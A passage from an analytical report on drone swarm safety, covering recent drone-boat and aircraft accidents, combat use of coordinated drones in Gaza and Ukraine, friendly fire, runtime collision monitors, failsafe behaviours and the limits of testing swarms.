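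Only one drone boat was acting autonomously, so the accident was not a swarm failure, but it does suggest how a rule of this kind might behave in a swarm. If twelve boats in a marina had received the same mistaken command, they would also have tried to move away from one another. Even in a neat four-by-three grid, twelve boats need an area of 240 m by 160 m to stay 80 m apart.

### Two drone boats collide

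In July 2025, during another Navy test off California, a drone boat made by Saronic stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a boat made by its rival BlackSea hit it from the right, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans reported the collision for Reuters that August and had obtained videos of it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the BlackSea boat struck a wave just before impact, rode up out of the water and appeared to continue on its course.

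The published evidence doesn't show whether this was a swarm collision, with one partly failed member in the path of another. BlackSea's boat can operate autonomously or by remote control, and the accounts do not establish which mode it was in. Its sensors might have missed the stalled boat, or its software might have detected the boat and failed to avoid it. A person might have been steering it, or a broken link might have left it following an old order. The video is consistent with all four explanations, and each would need a different remedy.

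Jeans's only source on the cause, an anonymous person with direct knowledge, blamed both the July collision and the June capsizing on a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. Two other people told Jeans that the Pentagon had since paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The pause suggests official concern but does not show that L3Harris's software caused the collision.

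There is also reason to doubt that these boats were working as a swarm. They belonged to Replicator, a Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of drones quickly. Manson writes that after the June accident, the programme's creators were still not comfortable sending an uncrewed boat where it would have to coordinate with other vehicles.

### Crashes of single aircraft

Press coverage often groups these events with crashes of individual drones. In November 2025, an Altius, a winged drone made by Anduril, nosedived 8,000 feet (about 2.4 km) into the ground after a military plane released it above Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force test summary for both crashes and gives no cause for either.

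In its reply, Anduril described a software problem with an Altius launch tube, which it found during checks and fixed two days before a successful flight. That problem does not explain why the two drones fell. More is public about the Ghost X, a small helicopter drone that spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed.

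The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the Altius crashes as a hazard because they caused no direct harm. It also treats them as failures of an AI system, which is premature because no cause has been published and a jammed wing or a flat battery can also crash an autonomous aircraft.

None of these crashes involved two drones affecting each other, so they provide no evidence about emergent behaviour. They could help a swarm's designers estimate how many drones will fail during a mission, but only if someone publishes the number of comparable flights. Two crashes would be alarming in 20 air launches but might be acceptable in 500 if the drone is cheap. Anduril told Reuters that the failures were isolated examples across hundreds of tests and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could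 not determine how many Altius test flights had failed.

### Where the failures came from

In the three cases with the clearest explanations, people made important mistakes, but the equipment also contributed. The Melbourne crew missed a dangerous wind speed, which their software displayed without an alarm. The Orlando crew did not send a file, and drones there could show green without their flight paths. In California, an operator sent the wrong command, and a single accidental message was enough to release the boat's safety lock. In each case, a change to the equipment could have caught the mistake.

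A software fault most likely idled the boats, since Anduril itself blamed one. Communications problems may have contributed to the Sydney losses and the July collision, but the evidence for both is provisional. Only the Ghost X clearly had a hardware failure, if the maker's account is right.

The shows also demonstrate that separate errors can become collisions when many drones fly close together. A single drone on a wrong path over Lake Eola might have landed harmlessly, but hundreds flying together could hit one another. This interaction is physical, and a planner could reduce it by leaving wider gaps between drones. There is no evidence that the show drones made the accidents worse by copying, avoiding or following their neighbours.

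Groups that coordinate are a better place to look for that kind of interaction. The nearest example from a military exercise is the traffic jam during the mass launch at Fort Campbell, and nobody has shown that it led to a crash. The absence of a confirmed emergent accident is only mildly reassuring, because few large groups have flown under emergent control and the armed forces that test them do not have to publish what goes wrong.

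### How far press reports can establish a cause

Journalists can establish that an accident happened. According to TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, Reuters confirmed the collision videos with two sources, matched the landscape and the boat's structure to other images, and identified the name GARC-096 on one boat. These checks are good evidence of the place, the vessels and the impact.

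The cause of an accident is much harder to establish, as the June capsizing shows. In August 2025, Jeans reported that the towed drone boat had suddenly accelerated and that a source blamed software and human error. The Maritime Executive quoted a more specific explanation, an inadvertent command that started the engine, and wrote that the drone had hit the support boat. In Manson's later account, the drone's erratic movements capsized the support boat while the two were still tied together, and the drone turned towards it afterwards. Only her account mentions the 80 m separation rule, which may have been involved.

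The people who talk to reporters also have interests. Companies are competing for contracts, and sailors may want their safety complaints taken seriously. Anduril fairly points out that a list of failures can mislead without the number of successful tests. But the company and the military have those figures and could answer the criticism by publishing them.

The Melbourne investigators had much better evidence: a recording of the control screen with sound, footage from city cameras and interviews with both pilots. They ruled out false satellite signals by comparing the drones' reported positions with the camera footage. The ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) appeared two years and a day after the accident. For the July collision, the equivalent evidence would be each boat's record of its control mode, the orders it received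 and what its sensors detected in the last minute before impact.

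## What does combat use show?

Armed forces have used small groups of coordinated drones in combat since at least 2021. In every case with a detailed public account, people chose the targets or the area to attack. None of these accounts traces a death to the way the drones reacted to one another. The best-known friendly-fire cases involve single drones or air defences, but a swarm would face the same jamming, look-alike aircraft and hurried decisions.

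| Claimed use | Drones | Coordination | Human role | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, May 2021 | Small groups, no exact figure | Each drone watched its own patch of ground | Commanders approved attacks | Israeli officers, through the press |
| Ukraine, Swarmer software, from 2024 | Usually 3, up to 8 | Drones decide which one bombs and when | Operator sets the zone and orders the attack | A Ukrainian officer and the maker |
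| Ukraine, Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | 117 | None described | Shared with autopilot and machine vision | Outside analyst |
| Ukraine, drones with Auterion software, up to 2026 | About 6,000 strikes in total | None described | A person confirms the target | The maker's chief executive |
| Russia, large salvos | Hundreds | No software for planning the salvo as a whole | Not described | Outside analyst |

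### Gaza, 2021

During an 11-day conflict with Hamas in May 2021, an Israeli paratrooper company flew groups of quadcopters made by the arms manufacturer Elbit Systems. The Times of Israel describes small flocks over southern Gaza in which each drone watched a specific patch of land. After a rocket or mortar launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the source. The paratroopers' commander said his unit had flown more than 30 sorties, which gathered intelligence and helped other drones attack.

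Defense Update, a trade publication, describes a larger role for the swarms. It reports that the company assessed possible targets at its command post, and that drone swarms then struck the chosen ones and checked the damage, all within minutes. The commander's description fits the more limited account better, though both could be true if some of the unit's drones carried weapons.

In Defense One's *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021), the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn called this the first combat use of a true swarm. But he wrote that the capability did not seem particularly sophisticated and that there was no indication the drones decided whom to kill. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, told the Times of Israel it was unclear whether the attacks were the first of their kind.

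The drones flown in Gaza seem to have followed a shared search plan. If each searches only its own area, a drone that mistakes a shadow for a launcher sends one false report to a person, and no rule draws neighbouring drones towards the shadow. The flights therefore provide little evidence about emergent control.

### Ukraine's three-drone attacks

The most detailed account of coordinated drones in combat comes from Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* relies on a senior Ukrainian officer and on Swarmer, the company that makes the drones' software. The officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had flown up to eight. Swarmer's chief executive said the company had tested it with 25 drones.

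In a common mission, one reconnaissance drone and two bombers attack a Russian trench. The operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage once they spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones decide among themselves which one releases its bombs and when. They can also adapt if one runs low on battery.

It is unclear when the operator gives the command to engage. If the operator sees the trench before ordering the attack, the drones determine only the sequence and timing of the strikes. If the operator gives the order before the search begins, the software also determines what counts as an enemy position, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. Swarmer told the Journal that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, which suggests that the operator sees the trench first.

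These missions also still involve one person for each drone, which is far from one person directing a hundred drones. Three people run each mission: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. The officer said the same mission would take nine people without the software.

The officer described one coordination failure, in which the drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. This can easily happen if each drone sends a separate message to every other drone, because three drones then send 6 messages per round, eight send 56 and 25 send 600. An overloaded network delays messages, which can make drones oscillate or act on old positions. The overload is evidence of a hazard, but the Journal reports no crash or misdirected attack from it.

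It is hard to tell how often Ukraine uses swarms. Swarmer says in a press release that its software entered combat in April 2024 and has since been used in more than 100,000 missions. The company licenses the software mainly to drone manufacturers, and a mission by a single drone could count towards that total. Swarmer's start date is also several months earlier than the Journal's. The Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had first used the technology about a year before, to lay mines.

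Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, told the Journal that the Ukrainian missions fell short of what many would consider a full swarm, which might be hundreds of drones reacting autonomously. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by RUSI in 2026, he writes that nobody has used swarms "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields. He prefers to describe current technology as one operator controlling several vehicles. His view is compatible with the officer's account, since three drones can coordinate which one bombs first, but this is coordination on a very small scale.

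### Autonomous strikes and large salvos

Counts of autonomous strikes are much larger, but they include strikes by lone drones that steer themselves into a target. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that drones with its software have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, according to RTVI, a Russian-language outlet relaying a Bloomberg report. He adds that hundreds of strikes have used automatic target recognition. The 6,000 could include very few swarm attacks or none, and the figure comes from a company that sells the technology.

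The same report describes a demonstration on a Maryland farm in which five Auterion quadcopters flew in a V formation and hit a tank one after another with chalk charges. An operator had assigned each drone its own part of the tank. The demonstration showed coordination, but it was not combat use.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes how a single Lupynis drone, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, carries out an autonomous strike. A pilot flies the drone by hand towards the target and selects the target on a screen. The drone then locks on, and its onboard computer flies the last 500 m, which would take about 18 seconds at an assumed speed of 100 km/h.

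A member of the company's test team told NPR that such drones are useful because they are hard to jam, and that having humans choose the target is a safeguard. That safeguard protects people only until the drone locks on. If someone then steps out of a house beside the target, the pilot needs a working link to call off the attack, but jamming may well have cut that link and left the drone flying itself.

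Using many drones in one attack also doesn't make them a swarm. In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bombers with 117 partly autonomous drones that used autopilot software and machine vision. Tollast calls the attack "swarm-like". He also writes that Russia has launched salvos of hundreds of drones without software that would let one team plan the whole attack. He says there is evidence that these salvos were less efficient than smaller ones.

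Russia is also developing swarm technology, but the analysts the Journal consulted in 2025 knew of no country that used it regularly in combat until they heard about the Ukrainian missions.

### A friendly drone marked as hostile

The closest case on record to swarm-related friendly fire involved a single attack drone. According to reports in January 2026, a Ukrainian crew flying interceptor drones destroyed a Ukrainian Switchblade 600, an American-made attack drone with an anti-tank warhead. The crew mistook it for a V2U, a Russian attack drone that looks similar.

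Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in radio and electronic warfare, later said the Switchblade was on its way to an important target when Ukrainian jamming cut off its control, according to the Ukrainian news outlet Novyny Donbasu. He said it returned to a reserve point and began circling near Ukrainian positions. The monitoring system then marked it as hostile, and the interceptors destroyed it.

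Most of these steps make sense individually. The jammer was there to stop Russian drones, and flying to a known point is a reasonable fail-safe for a drone that has lost contact. But an unidentified drone circling over friendly troops looks like a threat. Beskrestnov says interceptor pilots have only seconds to identify a target while their commanders demand immediate results.

Forsal, a Polish news site, puts more of the blame on the interceptor's operator, who it says attacked without verifying the target. The two accounts are compatible if the operator trusted the system's label, but they suggest different remedies. Training might make operators check the target more carefully, though it would help little if the two drones are almost indistinguishable on the screen. A system with information on where friendly drones go after losing contact could have corrected the label before the operator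 had to decide. Forsal also notes that most drones at the front have no advanced IFF equipment.

This was fratricide, but nobody is reported to have been hurt and no swarm was involved. If the jammer had cut off a swarm of twenty drones with the same fail-safe, all twenty might have gone to the same point and circled there. The interceptor crews would have had twenty unidentified aircraft above their own positions and no extra time to examine each one.

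### Errors in both directions

Defenders at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, may have made the opposite mistake on 28 January 2024, when an enemy drone hit the base, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, reported the next day that an American drone had been returning to the base at about the same time. Two officials told them that the defenders may have confused the two drones, and that nobody had tried to shoot the enemy one down.

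This is weak evidence of misidentification. The officials spoke anonymously and described their information as preliminary. The enemy drone was also flying low, and the defenders would also have held their fire if they had never detected it.

The possibility of this mistake shows why defenders cannot simply wait longer before shooting. Waiting might have saved the Switchblade, but it would make an attack like the one on Tower 22 more likely to succeed. Large swarms would make the choice harder. An enemy drone that joins forty friendly drones on their way home is difficult to pick out, and a defender who fires at every unidentified aircraft will probably destroy some friendly ones.

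The Patriot batteries mentioned earlier are an older and deadlier example. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing two people in a British Tornado and one in an American F/A-18. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar, and the Patriot crew, like the Ukrainian interceptor operator, had little time to question that classification.

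### Civilian harm

Some of the most serious allegations of civilian harm from small armed drones also come from Gaza, but they concern single drones rather than swarms. In NPR's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024), Adeeb Shaqfa says he was walking with his 32-year-old son in Rafah on a quiet afternoon when a quadcopter shot his son and then shot people who tried to help. The Israeli military told NPR that it was unaware of the incident and that the account did not align with its directives.

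Syed et al. (2026), writing for Brown University's Costs of War project, examine the armed drones that individual Israeli soldiers deploy in Gaza. They conclude that Israel's use of these drones raises serious questions about its compliance with international humanitarian law. If such accounts are accurate, the main issue is what people ordered or allowed the drones to do. The accounts are not evidence of swarms failing, although a witness under several drones could not tell whether the drones were coordinating.

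The drones flown in 2021 helped to find dozens of targets, which other weapons then attacked. If one of those attacks killed a bystander, whoever recorded the death would probably attribute it to the mortar or aircraft. Searching for "civilians killed by a drone swarm" would therefore miss deaths that resulted from a swarm's mistaken report.

Commentators often cite Libya as the first place where an autonomous weapon killed someone, and some add that the weapon was part of a swarm. The claim is based on a 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts. The panel wrote that in 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued retreating fighters with armed drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. It said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

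This describes what the weapons could do. The panel did not attribute any particular death to a Kargu-2, establish that one had chosen its own target, or show that several had coordinated. The attacks targeted fighters and their supply convoys. Autonomous weapons may therefore have had an early use in Libya, but the case is poor evidence about swarms or harm to civilians.

### Why the record is thin

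Armed forces have little reason to publish details of a new weapon, especially its failures. Israel kept its paratrooper company secret until after the 2021 fighting. According to the Journal, the Israeli military does not appear to have discussed swarms publicly since then, and some experts suspect technical difficulties. Ukraine had used Swarmer's software for about a year before the Journal reported it.

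Combat also destroys evidence. An attack drone usually blows up along with its onboard records, and investigators can't reach one that falls behind enemy lines. They would need those records to tell a software fault from jamming, enemy fire or a flat battery. Even when they could recover a drone, they may not think it worth the effort. Ukraine produced more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, so losing one is routine. By contrast, Australian investigators spent two years on the light-show accident in Melbourne.

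People may not recognise an accident at first, either. They initially shared the video of the Switchblade's destruction as an example of a successful interception. Forsal suggests that many similar cases may go unnoticed unless someone posts them online.

Incident databases do not fill the gap. The OECD database that lists the Altius crashes relies partly on AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021) calls the Gaza drones "fully autonomous" and reports numerous militant deaths. These claims go well beyond the accounts of the unit's commander and Kallenborn.

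The database's labels are also inconsistent. The database lists OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Driven Drone Swarms in Conflict with Russia* as an incident, meaning that harm occurred, because the drones destroyed Russian military assets. It lists OECD's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Swarm Drones for Military Use* as a hazard because developers were still testing the drones and nobody had reported any harm. The database can therefore count an attack that went as planned as an incident and a conference presentation as a hazard.

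The lack of public reports of wrong attacks is weak evidence that they are rare. Suppose a unit flew 100 swarm missions and the public heard of no wrong attack. If every wrong attack became public, the rate could be as high as about 3% per mission, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of 100 missions without one (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If only one wrong attack in ten became public, the rate could be as high as about 30%. Nobody knows what share becomes public, and neither the Ukrainian officer nor Swarmer has published a count of missions that went wrong.

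## What can stop a failure once the swarm is moving?

A swarm can go wrong faster than an operator can react, so many protections during a mission have to be automatic. A collision monitor can keep working drones apart if its warnings arrive in time. A drone that can no longer fly its mission safely can stop, land, return or follow a preset plan, though each option is dangerous in some situations. Collision monitors cannot determine whether a target is lawful, so preventing wrong attacks depends more on limiting where and when the drones may attack and on having a person approve the target.

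### How a collision monitor works

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler system that watches a vehicle during operation and overrides it when it is about to break a safety limit. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, describe outdoor trials of one on a swarm of eight small quadcopters. Every half-second, each drone starts a new round of checks:

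1. It calculates a box containing the positions it could reach in the next 4 seconds, allowing for errors in its measured position and velocity.
2. It broadcasts the box to the other drones, along with the time of the calculation.
3. When a box arrives from another drone, it discards the box if those 4 seconds have already passed.
4. Otherwise, it checks whether the other drone's box overlaps its own.
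5. If the boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

The monitor does not need to know why two drones are converging. In the trials, the drones were following a target on the ground when the researchers ordered them all to the same point at the same height, imitating a faulty command from the swarm's controller. The monitor detected all 140 attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds before impact. That is a strong result for real aircraft in wind, though 140 successes cannot rule out rarer failures. (The paper also counts 140 individual drone flights, so these may not have been 140 separate events involving the whole swarm.)

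The method produces false alarms. Each box covers the full 4 seconds, so it shows where a drone might be but not when. At 10 m/s, the box is at least 40 m long. If one drone followed 20 m behind another at the same speed, their boxes would overlap and the follower would brake, although it would never catch up. The ten-drone flock described earlier, which kept gaps of 6 to 10 m at up to 4 m/s, would probably have set off this monitor repeatedly. Shortening the horizon would shrink the boxes but leave less time to react.

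The size of each box also depends on computing time, because the software starts with an oversized box and refines it until time runs out. In one example, two drones' boxes overlapped after 1 millisecond of computing but not after 50. The researchers chose 5 milliseconds because further refinement made little difference compared with the GPS error.

The boxes also depend on assumptions that can be wrong. They project each drone's current motion, so a drone that turns sharply could leave its box until the next calculation. A drone whose position estimate is badly wrong broadcasts a box in the wrong place. Helicopters, enemy drones and buildings don't broadcast boxes, so a swarm needs other sensors to avoid them.

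### When warnings are lost or late

In the trials, drones received only about 60% of the boxes they should have received. In the first round of flights, messages took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average, and the slowest took 0.97 seconds. Two drones had much longer worst-case delays than the rest in that round, although all eight had identical hardware and software. In the second round, the slowest message took 2.77 seconds. The radio was a much tighter constraint than the computer, which could in theory have checked boxes from almost 4,000 drones every half-second.

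Phillips and colleagues argue that repetition makes up for the losses. If each message has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance that at least one of five arrives is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

This is correct only if the losses are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for repeated abort orders. Suppose a hill or a jammer blocks the link completely 20% of the time, for several seconds at a stretch, and 25% of messages are lost the rest of the time. The overall loss is still 40%, but the chance that at least one of five messages arrives is only about 80%.

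The test may also have understated how serious the losses would be in an ordinary near miss. When eight drones head for one point, each can receive a warning from any of the other seven. Once all the boxes overlap, a drone has about a 1 in 600 chance of missing all seven warnings in one round, again assuming the losses are independent. A drone on a collision course with a single neighbour has only one source of warnings.

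The five messages must also arrive before the collision. Let T be the horizon, b the message delay and P the period between checks, and suppose a drone is flying towards a stationary one. The first box to reveal the danger leaves the stationary drone T seconds before impact and arrives b seconds later, when T − b seconds remain. Four more messages follow at intervals of P, so the fifth arrives by the moment of impact only if

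4P ≤ T − b, or P ≤ (T − b)/4

The paper gives P = (T + b)/4, but its definitions lead to a minus sign. With a plus sign, slower messages would allow the drones to check less often, when in fact the drones would need to check more often.

Even the corrected formula leaves no time to brake. At the illustrative speed of 10 m/s and braking rate of 5 m/s² used earlier, a drone needs 10 m to stop, so it has to start braking at least a second before it would otherwise hit something. The last column of the table allows for this.

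| Message delay | Longest period for five messages before impact | Longest period with time to brake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s, the upper end of the first-round averages | 0.85 s | 0.60 s |
| 0.97 s, the first round's worst | 0.76 s | 0.51 s |
| 2.5 s, near the second round's worst | 0.375 s | 0.125 s |

The half-second period used in the trials was therefore short enough for the delays in the first round but too long for the worst delays in the second. If every message took 2.5 seconds, only two would arrive in time for the drone to stop, and the chance of receiving at least one of them would be 84%. Most messages were much faster. The average warning was 3.2 seconds out of a possible 4, which suggests that one of the first messages usually got through.

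Checking more often is only a partial solution, because it adds messages to a radio network that is already losing 40% of them. A longer horizon would help without adding traffic, but it would make the boxes larger and false alarms more common.

### Keeping the monitor independent

A monitor gives little protection if the software it watches can ignore it. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, using a simulation with two drones and a ground vehicle. They tampered with one drone's steering software so that it steered towards a building and ignored the monitor's veto. They tested two setups with the same monitor and rules. When the steering software was responsible for applying the veto, the drone hit the building in all ten runs. When a separate program blocked the unsafe commands before they reached the autopilot, the drone stopped about 6 m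 short in all ten.

The separate program ran on the same computer as the rest of the software, so an attacker or a fault that took over the whole machine could have defeated it. In August 2026, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues published *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, a design that puts the monitor on its own hardware. They use civil aviation's design assurance levels, which run from A, the strictest, to E. They assign the monitor to level B and the swarm software to level D, reasoning that a monitor held to a stricter standard can contain the errors of software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Nobody has yet built, certified or flown the system.

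The monitor rates each drone's navigation, propulsion and communication, and shares the ratings with the swarm. If a motor fails to reach its commanded speed, the monitor limits the drone's speed, and the other drones take over its more demanding tasks. This could keep a partly failed drone from slowing or misleading its neighbours.

The required detection coverage comes from a short calculation. The designers want fewer than one uncontrolled crash per drone in 10 million flight hours. They assume that the flight computer develops a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor's own hardware fails undetected once in 100 million. If C is the share of dangerous faults that the monitor catches, then

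10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

which gives C > 0.9991. The monitor can miss at most 9 dangerous faults in every 10,000. If the flight computer failed ten times as often, the requirement would rise to 0.99991. Someone would have to inject faults deliberately to find out whether a real monitor reaches either figure.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor and the computer it watches fail independently, but a shared power supply or clock could make them fail together. Some of the timing is tight, too. With the paper's example figures, a drone with a faulty motor tips too far to recover after about 93 milliseconds, slightly less than the 100 milliseconds the design allows for detecting the fault and responding. Giacomossi and colleagues leave the exact limit to be checked on real hardware.

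The coverage figure concerns faults in individual drones, which is a bigger limitation for an indirectly controlled swarm. Twelve healthy drones circling a burnt-out lorry would all have normal ratings. The design's three monitoring rules don't set a minimum distance between drones, and the design leaves collision avoidance to level D software, so a swarm would still need something like the box-checking monitor. The extra hardware suits drones heavier than about 10 kg, which excludes many of the small, cheap ones that make large swarms affordable.

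A monitor can also miss a danger that its sensors don't cover. In an early version of the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, the software issued a new mission each time a camera reconfirmed the same intruder. It gave each mission to the nearest drone, which changed as the intruder moved. Each assignment was sensible on its own, but together they sent two simulated drones after the same target, and the drones collided. Their monitors were working, but each drone's only proximity sensor pointed forward, and the drones approached each other from above, below and the side. The researchers fixed the problem by assigning each target only once.

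A faulty clock can also make a monitor fail. In the same study, a clock stuck at zero made the monitor treat all its sensor readings as unreliable and ground a healthy vehicle. When the clock froze at a plausible time instead, the monitor kept treating sensors as reliable after they had stopped reporting. The first failure prevents a crash but lets an attacker ground the vehicle, while the second could let a drone collide with something.

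### Stop, land, return or follow a preset plan?

Once a monitor detects a danger, the best response depends on what has failed and on how many drones have the same problem at once.

*Stopping* gives the drones and the operator time. It worked in the eight-drone trials because quadcopters can hover and the ground station could send the all-clear. If jamming blocks that signal, the drones have to hover until their batteries run low or another rule applies. Fixed-wing drones can't stop in the air, and a stopped boat can become an obstacle, as the idled Navy boats did.

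*Landing* requires less working equipment than flying home. In the design by Giacomossi and colleagues, a drone lands when its satellite positioning becomes too unreliable. That is reasonable in the case they analyse, a search drone over sparsely populated country, but an armed drone over a town could come down in a street with a live warhead. An enemy could also bring down the whole swarm by jamming every drone's positioning at once.

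*Returning* avoids leaving drones in dangerous places, but it needs working navigation and enough battery charge. The same design sends a drone home when it loses its radio link, and gives each drone its own height so that drones returning together don't collide. With 10 m between levels, however, fifty drones would occupy 490 m of altitude, and some would have to cross others' levels to reach their own. Friendly air defences can also mistake returning drones for an attack, as apparently happened when Ukrainian interceptors destroyed the Switchblade.

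*Following a preset plan* lets a drone continue without instructions. This is fairly safe for a surveillance drone finishing its route, but an armed drone may attack based on old information. Suppose planners choose a missile launcher's coordinates 40 minutes before the attack. If the launcher leaves and a bus parks there, a drone that reverts to those coordinates will hit the bus. Planners could instead make the fallback target a patch of empty ground, which would waste the weapon, but they would still need to know that the ground was empty. It is also dangerous if only some drones revert to the old plan, since they may fly through airspace that the others now use.

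Faults can also trigger conflicting rules. Jamming might cut the radio link, which tells the drone to return home, and disrupt satellite positioning, which tells it to land. The design resolves this by checking whether the drone can still navigate home and landing it if not. In an armed swarm, disarming the warheads before the drones return or land would reduce the danger, although a falling drone could still injure someone.

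### Why safe flight does not prevent a wrong attack

Collision monitors work because their rules depend on things a drone can measure, such as distance and speed. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the target is, whether the people there are fighting or surrendering, and how the expected civilian harm compares with the military gain. A monitor built to assess lawfulness would need its own recognition software and much of the commander's knowledge. It would no longer be simple, and if it were trained on the same images as the drone's targeting software, it might make the same mistakes.

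The collision rule must also have an exception for drones designed to explode against their targets, and the targeting software determines where that exception applies. If the software has mistaken a friendly lorry for a launcher, the collision monitor will not stop the drone from hitting the lorry.

Area limits are easier to enforce because the drone only has to compare its position with a boundary. In the August 2026 design, the flight-control software makes this comparison instead of the less trusted swarm software. The boundary needs a margin for turning and for position errors. If the drone's position estimate is off by 200 m, the drone can be up to 200 m outside the boundary while its software shows it inside.

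A Swedish test reported in September 2026 shows how much software can decide within an area limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a single drone found several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's parameters, and someone pressed a button to start it. A backup pilot stood by, but the drone needed no communication during the flight. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

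The public accounts say little about how the area limit worked. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the software company's description of an Arctic test that may have been a different flight, mentions no area limit, but it says the software can switch to a higher-priority target during the mission without asking an operator. At the speed it gives, roughly 20 m/s, a drone could fly about 6 km in 320 seconds, so a time limit alone would leave a large area where the drone could find a wrong target.

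A strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, shows what can happen when people choose only the area to attack. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* relays the findings of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. They concluded that in July Russian operators sent a single drone towards the area around a petrol station and that the drone chose its own target, most likely propane tanks. Three civilians died. The investigators found no communication antennas on the drones they recovered, which suggests that nobody could have called off the attack. The Ukrainian side has an interest in how the attack is portrayed, and no swarm was involved. If the account is right, though, the drone may have stayed within its intended area and still killed civilians.

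Human approval adds a judgement about the particular target. In their simulation, Borghoff and colleagues fed the system forged sensor reports of an intruder. The software confirmed the threat in every run but launched a mission only when the supervisor authorised it. The supervisor was a script that always approved or always refused, so the experiment shows that a refusal prevents the launch, but not that a person would recognise the forgery.

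Approval should also expire, because the target may move or civilians may arrive afterwards. In the simulation, each confirmation of a threat lasted 10 seconds, and the camera kept renewing it for the roughly 8.5 seconds that the intruder was in view, so the supervisor had about 18.5 seconds to decide. Authorisations given at 10 seconds always led to a mission, and those given at 20 seconds never did. A longer limit would give a person more time to examine the evidence but would let the drones act on older information.

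The approval step must also be impossible to bypass. When the researchers sent a forged mission order straight to the software that assigns tasks, a drone set off without authorisation. The collision monitor stopped it about 6 m from a building, but that distance would do little to protect the occupants if the drone were carrying a bomb. An armed drone needs a check for valid approval between its swarm software and its weapon release, in hardware that the swarm software cannot override.

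## How are swarms tested, and what can a test prove?

Developers test a swarm in stages, usually starting with simulation and ending with an exercise that involves soldiers and real aircraft. A test can reveal a fault, and a long run of successes can show that failures are probably rare under the same conditions. Testing can't show that the swarm is safe in untested conditions, and a swarm can encounter far more situations than anyone could test. Armed forces have published too little about their recent trials for an outsider to estimate a failure rate.

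Engineers call this work verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in real conditions. A swarm could pass verification and fail validation if, for example, its specification did not cover friendly lorries.

### Why testing each drone is not enough

Suppose each of the twelve drones in the valley is programmed to circle anything that looks like a launcher and to leave after 60 seconds unless a neighbour is circling it too. An engineer tests each drone alone over the burnt-out lorry, and each leaves after a minute. But if two drones arrive together, each sees the other circling, and neither leaves until its battery runs low. Every drone passed its test because the fault appears only when at least two drones circle the same object.

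A test with two drones would find that fault, but others may appear only with more drones or in an unusual arrangement. Butler and colleagues warn that fleets can fail in ways that nobody could predict by analysing one vehicle, and that the number of possible states grows exponentially with fleet size. If each drone can be in one of six states, such as searching or avoiding a neighbour, every additional drone multiplies the number of combinations by six.

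| Drones | Combinations of states | Combinations if only the number in each state matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 252 |
| 12 | 2.2 billion | 6,188 |
| 50 | About 8 × 10³⁸ | 3.5 million |

A computer checking a million combinations a second would need about 36 minutes for twelve drones and far longer than the age of the universe for fifty. These figures leave out position, speed, battery charge and everything the enemy might do.

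The last column shows the effect of a counting abstraction, a shortcut that records how many vehicles are in each state but not which ones. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combines it with model checking to study five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom. In model checking, a program explores every state of a mathematical model to determine whether a requirement always holds, or how likely it is to hold.

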